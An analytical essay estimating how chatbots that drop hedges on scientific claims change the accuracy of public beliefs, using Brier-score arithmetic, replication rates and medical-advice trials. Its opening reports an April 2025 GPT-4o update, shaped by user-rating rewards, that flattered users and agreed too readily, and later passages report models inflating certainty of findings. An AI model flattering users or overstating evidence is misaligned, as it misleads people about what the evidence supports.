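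In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It withdrew the update within days, after widespread complaints.

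The episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI published no figures on hedging. It does show that quick ratings from users can push a released model in a direction its developer doesn't want, which makes the third claim more plausible. Complaints like those that led to the reversal are less likely to correct missing hedges. Users could see that the updated model was praising bad ideas, but a reader whose summary leaves out the word "may" would have to check the original paper to notice the omission.

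## Estimating the combined effect on the accuracy of public belief

Researchers have mostly studied the steps between a dropped hedge and public belief one at a time. Estimating the combined effect therefore requires multiplying results from different experiments and surveys, and filling the gaps with assumptions. The estimate is rough, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most and when dropping a hedge makes beliefs more accurate.

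### The cost of a missing hedge for one reader

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability someone assigns to a claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, while someone who is 50% confident scores 0.25 either way.

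Suppose that a claim has a probability *p* of being true, given the evidence, and that a reader's degree of belief in it is *b*. The reader scores (1 − *b*)² with probability *p*, and *b*² with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the limits of the evidence, and no reader can avoid it. The term (*b* − *p*)² is the penalty for believing the claim too much or too little. Because the gap is squared, the penalty for being 20 points off is four times the penalty for being 10 points off.

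If hedged wording leaves the reader's belief at *h* and unhedged wording leaves it at *u*, the unavoidable term cancels, and dropping the hedge changes the expected score by

(*u* − *p*)² − (*h* − *p*)² = (*u* − *h*)(*u* + *h* − 2*p*).

A positive result means a less accurate belief. When *u* is higher than *h*, the result is positive only if *p* is below their midpoint. Comparing simple distances from the evidence gives the same break-even point, but the Brier score also gives the size of the gain or loss.

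For example, if *h* is 0.60 and *u* is 0.80, the midpoint is 0.70. Dropping the hedge then raises the expected score by 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 if the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and lowers it by 0.08 if the chance is 90%.

The formula is linear in *p*, so if a chatbot inflates many claims and readers respond to all of them the same way, the average change depends only on the average *p*. A chatbot that inflated equal numbers of claims with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 would not change average accuracy, because its users would believe the weak claims too firmly but be better informed about the strong ones.

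### From one reader to the population

To turn this into an average for the public, multiply the change by three shares: the proportion of people exposed to chatbot answers, the proportion of those exposures that concern tentative findings, and the extra chance that a chatbot inflates such a finding compared with the source the person would otherwise have used. With plausible starting values, the result is

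0.32 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0026.

The inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults exposed | 0.32 | Measured | KFF's first 2026 poll, in which 32% of US adults had sought health information from AI in the past year |
| Share of exposures that concern tentative findings | 0.5 | Assumed | Ratings of medical evidence offer a rough check |
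| Extra chance of inflation | 0.2 | Borrowed from another task | Tests in which models rewrote or summarised a text they had been given |
| Belief after hedged wording | 0.60 | Assumed | An illustrative reader |
| Belief after unhedged wording | 0.80 | Assumed | A larger shift than experiments with AI answers suggest |
| Probability that a tentative claim is true | 0.5 | Borrowed from another task | Replication projects, which test whether a result recurs |

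The average is small because it spreads a large effect on a small share of people over everyone. The first three inputs multiply to 0.032, so if each user looked up one claim, about 3% of adults (about 8.6 million Americans) would become 20 points more confident in a tentative finding than a hedged account would have made them. A small average could therefore still involve many changed decisions. For example, someone who will take a supplement only if they are at least 70% sure it works would take it at 80% but not at 60%.

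The calculation also assumes that chatbots leave the well-established half of claims unchanged. Belem and colleagues found that most of their models toned down many of the most confident scientific sentences. If belief in a claim with a 90% chance of being true falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score worsens by 0.08, as much as when a chatbot inflates an even-odds claim. If chatbots did this to an extra one in ten established claims, the total would rise by half, to about 0.0038. If they instead made an extra one in ten sound firmer, with belief rising from 0.60 to 0.80, the total would fall by half.

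### How often findings hold up

Replication projects offer the most direct evidence on *p* for new findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that, averaged over all fields, about half of papers replicated, with rates ranging from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. The differences between fields could easily be due to chance, partly because the education figure comes from only 13 papers.

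A replication rate only approximates the probability that a claim is true. In 40.4% of papers the repeat found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. A null result is weaker evidence against a claim than a contradictory one. The repeats could almost always detect effects of the original size, but real effects may be much smaller. A study with the median sample of 545 people would detect a correlation of 0.10, the median in the repeats, only about 65% of the time. If a quarter of the null results missed a real effect, *p* would be about 0.59, and the loss of accuracy from the missing hedge in the example would fall from 0.08 to about 0.04.

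Other errors lower *p*. The original study and the replication may share a faulty measure or a hidden difference between the groups, and then the result will recur even though the explanation is wrong. If a chatbot turns "is associated with" into "prevents", the probability that the new claim is true may be well below the replication rate.

Findings that reach the public may also differ from those in academic journals. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) started with 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor or biological marker to a disease, and found newspaper coverage of 156. They compared each of the 156 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They counted a result as confirmed if the two agreed on whether there was an effect and in which direction, and the original effect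 was no more than twice as large as the pooled one.

The meta-analyses confirmed 48.7% of the studies that newspapers had covered. The rate was 34.0% for the first study of a question and 56.3% for later ones. It varied by subject, from 26% in psychiatry to 52% for physical diseases such as breast cancer and 63% in neurology. These rates may be slightly too high, because the meta-analyses generally included the study being checked.

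*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues, 2016) found an even wider range of confirmation rates among first studies that reported a significant effect. Meta-analyses confirmed 6.3% of those on psychiatric genetics and 86.4% of those that compared patients with healthy people on cognitive tests or behaviour. Real differences between patients and healthy people on these measures are often large, whereas a single gene usually has a tiny effect that a small study can find only by luck.

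Fitness advice may be particularly unreliable. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports that 28% of studies replicated. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of published attempts to repeat earlier work, gives a much higher success rate of 85.7% in health sciences. That figure comes from 42 studies, and the original researchers used their own definitions of success. The review's rate for psychology was 29.1%, or 51.0% excluding one document that covered 37 studies.

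The table applies the worked example to some of these rates. It assumes that every reader is 60% confident after a hedged account and 80% confident after an unhedged one.

| Kind of finding | Share confirmed | Change in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First studies in psychiatric genetics | 6.3% | +0.25 |
| Sports and exercise science | 28% | +0.17 |
| First studies reported by newspapers | 34.0% | +0.14 |
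| Economics papers | 42.5% | +0.11 |
| Psychology papers | 49.0% | +0.08 |
| Later studies reported by newspapers | 56.3% | +0.05 |
| Education papers | 63.1% | +0.03 |
| Health sciences, in the review of repeated studies | 85.7% | −0.06 |
| First studies of cognition and behaviour in patients | 86.4% | −0.07 |

In most of these fields, a reader whose confidence rises from 60% to 80% becomes less accurate. The exceptions matter for health information, because people often ask chatbots about treatments, and some treatments have far better support than a single new study could provide.

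#### Reviews of medical treatments

In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective...*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) examined 1,567 healthcare interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 5.6% had both high-quality evidence of a benefit on the main outcome and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. The full title ends with "according to high quality evidence". Without those words, it would suggest that researchers have shown most treatments to be useless, when in many cases good evidence is lacking.

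Howick and colleagues also recorded the best GRADE rating that each intervention received for any outcome. It was high for 12%, moderate for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%. If "tentative" means low or very low, 58% of these interventions qualify, so the assumed share of 0.5 looks reasonable. However, reviewers don't choose topics in proportion to how often people ask about them. Questions about common, well-tested drugs would lower the share, and questions about supplements would probably raise it.

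These ratings can't be converted into values of *p*, because *p* depends on exactly what the sentence claims. A low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, whether or not the treatment has some benefit. A claim that a drug "reduces pain" could be very likely true even if the evidence on how much it reduces pain is poor.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time and keeps everything else at its starting value.

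| What changes | Starting value | Alternative values | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults exposed | 0.32 | 0.20 or 0.60 | 0.0016 or 0.0048 |
| Share of exposures that concern tentative findings | 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.58 | 0.0013 or 0.0030 |
| Extra chance of inflation | 0.2 | 0 or 0.4 | 0 or 0.0051 |
| Belief after unhedged wording | 0.80 | 0.65 or 0.90 | 0.0004 or 0.0048 |
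| Both beliefs, still 20 points apart | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.50, or 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.0013 or 0.0045 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.34 | −0.0026 or 0.0046 |

The result depends less on how many people use chatbots for health than on the probability that the claim is true and the reader's starting belief. Survey estimates of the number of users differ, but replacing the lowest plausible figure with the highest only triples the result. Changing either of the other two inputs can turn a loss of accuracy into a gain, as when a sceptic's belief in the claim rises from 30% to 50%.

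The estimate also depends strongly on the size of the shift in belief. Wu and colleagues found that belief differed by five points, not 20, between hedged and plain AI answers. With a shift from 0.60 to 0.65, the loss of accuracy for one reader falls from 0.08 to 0.0125, and the population average falls from 0.0026 to 0.0004. The lower average is a better central estimate because it uses a measured change in people's own beliefs. It still depends on a starting belief of 60% that nobody measured, and on an experiment about facts and debating topics rather than new scientific findings.

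A lasting change in belief does more harm than one that fades, but the calculation doesn't account for how long a change lasts. If a 20-point shift fades to five points within a week, the harm falls by more than four fifths. Repeated exposure to the same unhedged claim could increase the harm.

Averages can also hide differences between users. Suppose that half of users move 20 points when a hedge disappears and the other half don't move at all. The average shift is 10 points, for which the formula gives an accuracy loss of 0.03. But the loss is 0.08 for the users who move and zero for the rest, so the true average is 0.04. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, applying an average shift to a public that includes a very trusting minority will understate the harm.

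Even if every input in the three shares took its highest value from the table and *p* fell to 0.34, the average would be only about 0.02. The estimate therefore doesn't support the claim that missing hedges alone are making the public drastically worse informed about science in general. They could still make beliefs about particular claims considerably less accurate.

### What people would otherwise have read

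The right comparison depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to preserve hedges should compare an unhedged answer with a hedged version of the same answer. Judging whether chatbots have made the public less well informed requires comparing their answers with the sources people would otherwise have used.

The main calculation used 0.2 for the extra chance of inflation, which suits someone who would otherwise have read the original research. That figure is near the top of the 11 to 23% range that Belem and colleagues found when models reworded whole abstracts. It is probably too high for someone who would otherwise have read the news. Models asked to write in a newspaper style inflated about 40% of findings, compared with around 30% in studies of human writers, so the extra chance would be about 0.1. If a chatbot's ordinary summaries inflate fewer claims than the news does, the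 extra chance is negative, and people who switch from news to chatbots see fewer inflated claims. These rates come from different measures, so even the sign of the extra chance is uncertain.

A person who reads nothing keeps the belief they already had. The table compares an unhedged chatbot answer, which leaves the reader's belief at 0.80, with three invented alternatives. A positive figure means the chatbot leaves the reader less accurate than the alternative would.

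| What the person would have read | Belief without the chatbot | Change if *p* = 0.5 | Change if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful source | 0.60 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| An exaggerated news story | 0.85 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | +0.09 | −0.15 |

Accuracy improves most for someone who knew nothing about a well-supported claim and learned of it from a chatbot. Suppose that half of users would otherwise have read exaggerated news, a fifth a careful source, and the rest nothing. The chatbot would then lower accuracy by 0.03 on even-odds claims and raise it by 0.06 on well-supported ones. If people asked about both kinds equally often, chatbots would improve accuracy on average. Keeping the hedges on even-odds claims would improve it further.

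#### Chatbots against ordinary search

When a trial assigns people to either a chatbot or their usual sources, researchers do not have to guess what people would have read without the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as though they had happened at home. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

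People who used chatbots named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases. The odds were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which implies a success rate of somewhat under half. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and people chose correctly about 43% of the time overall. When the models received the full scenarios without a human user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%.

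The conversations partly explain the gap. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of them closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but only 34.0% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones. Asked to justify a choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

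The trial does not support the idea that chatbots leave people better informed than search does, but it tests only part of the question, because participants diagnosed an illness rather than judging the strength of a scientific finding, and Bean and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbots hedged. The models are also old. A newer model might do better by asking users for missing details, but more knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since the tested models already did well without users. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI were also at least as accurate as those with it, but the AI gave wrong answers half the time.

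AI can also correct mistaken beliefs, as it did in Wu and colleagues' factual task, where it was always right. But persuasiveness doesn't guarantee an improvement, since Marcoccia and colleagues cite research that finds language models exceptionally persuasive even when they convey misinformation. A chatbot's firmness helps when good evidence contradicts a false belief, and the gain could easily outweigh the loss from several missing hedges on weaker claims.

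### Errors that many readers share

The estimate so far covers how accurate each person's beliefs are. Public decisions can also depend on the average belief, for instance when a government responds to opinion polls, and the accuracy of that average depends partly on whether people make the same mistake.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Five people read different sources and end up 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% confident. Their errors cancel, so their average belief is 50%. Five others use the same chatbot and all end up 60% confident. Individually, the chatbot users are more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.01 against 0.02 for the first group. But their average belief is 10 percentage points too high because their errors are all in the same direction.

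With thousands of readers, independent errors that are equally likely to go up or down would leave the average belief almost exactly right, but a shared bias would still leave it 10 points too high. In general, people's average squared error equals the squared error of their average belief plus the variance of their beliefs. A widely used model can reduce the variance while making the average less accurate.

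Whether users get the same errors also affects how the harm is spread across claims. In the main calculation, a chatbot inflates an extra fifth of tentative findings. Suppose all chatbot users, 32% of adults, ask about the same five tentative claims. If the chatbot inflates claims at random in each conversation, the public's average belief in every claim rises by about 1.3 points. If it always inflates the same claim and never the other four, average belief in that claim rises by 6.4 points. The average change in Brier score is the same in both cases, but in the second all the harm falls on one claim.

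Real chatbots probably fall between these extremes. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. One model's answers can therefore vary greatly even when the question hardly changes, and people also use different models. But most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested inflated certainty more often than they deflated it, so using several products would not remove the bias toward overstating certainty.

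In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that because most people use one of a few chatbots, an update to these models could move the beliefs of a whole population in one direction. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how large such a shift might be. The same concentration would also let a developer correct an error for everyone at once.

Newspapers share errors too. The 156 studies in the newspaper analysis generated 1,475 articles, an average of more than nine each. Of these, 234 covered first studies that meta-analyses later failed to confirm, but Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found only four articles that covered a later null result and told readers that it refuted the original claim. A chatbot could do better if it checked recent reviews before answering, but it would keep the error in circulation if it repeated the original claim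 because it appeared so often in the training data.

### Measuring the effect directly

A study of public beliefs before and after people start using chatbots would avoid many of these assumptions, but it would need to be very large. The sample needed depends on how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2, each person rates one claim, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

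| What researchers compare | Expected difference in Brier score | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole populations, with and without the effect | 0.0026 | about 96,000 |
| Chatbot users only | 0.008 | about 9,800 |
| Readers of one even-odds claim, if a missing hedge adds 5 points of belief | 0.0125 | about 4,000 |
| Readers of one even-odds claim, if a missing hedge adds 20 points of belief | 0.08 | about 100 |

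KFF's second poll, with 2,480 people, was far too small to detect an effect of this size, so finding no change in ordinary polls would be only weak evidence against one. Asking each person about many claims would reduce the number of people needed, but doubling the claims would not halve it, because someone who trusts one claim too much is likely to trust others too much.

A large study would not be enough on its own, because people who choose to use chatbots may already differ from those who don't. The same problem limits what KFF's comparison of vaccine beliefs can show. A company could solve it by giving randomly chosen users a version that preserves hedges, an experiment that would also show whether they kept using it. Weeks later, researchers could ask these users and users of the standard version about weakly and strongly supported claims they had looked up, and score the answers against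 systematic reviews.
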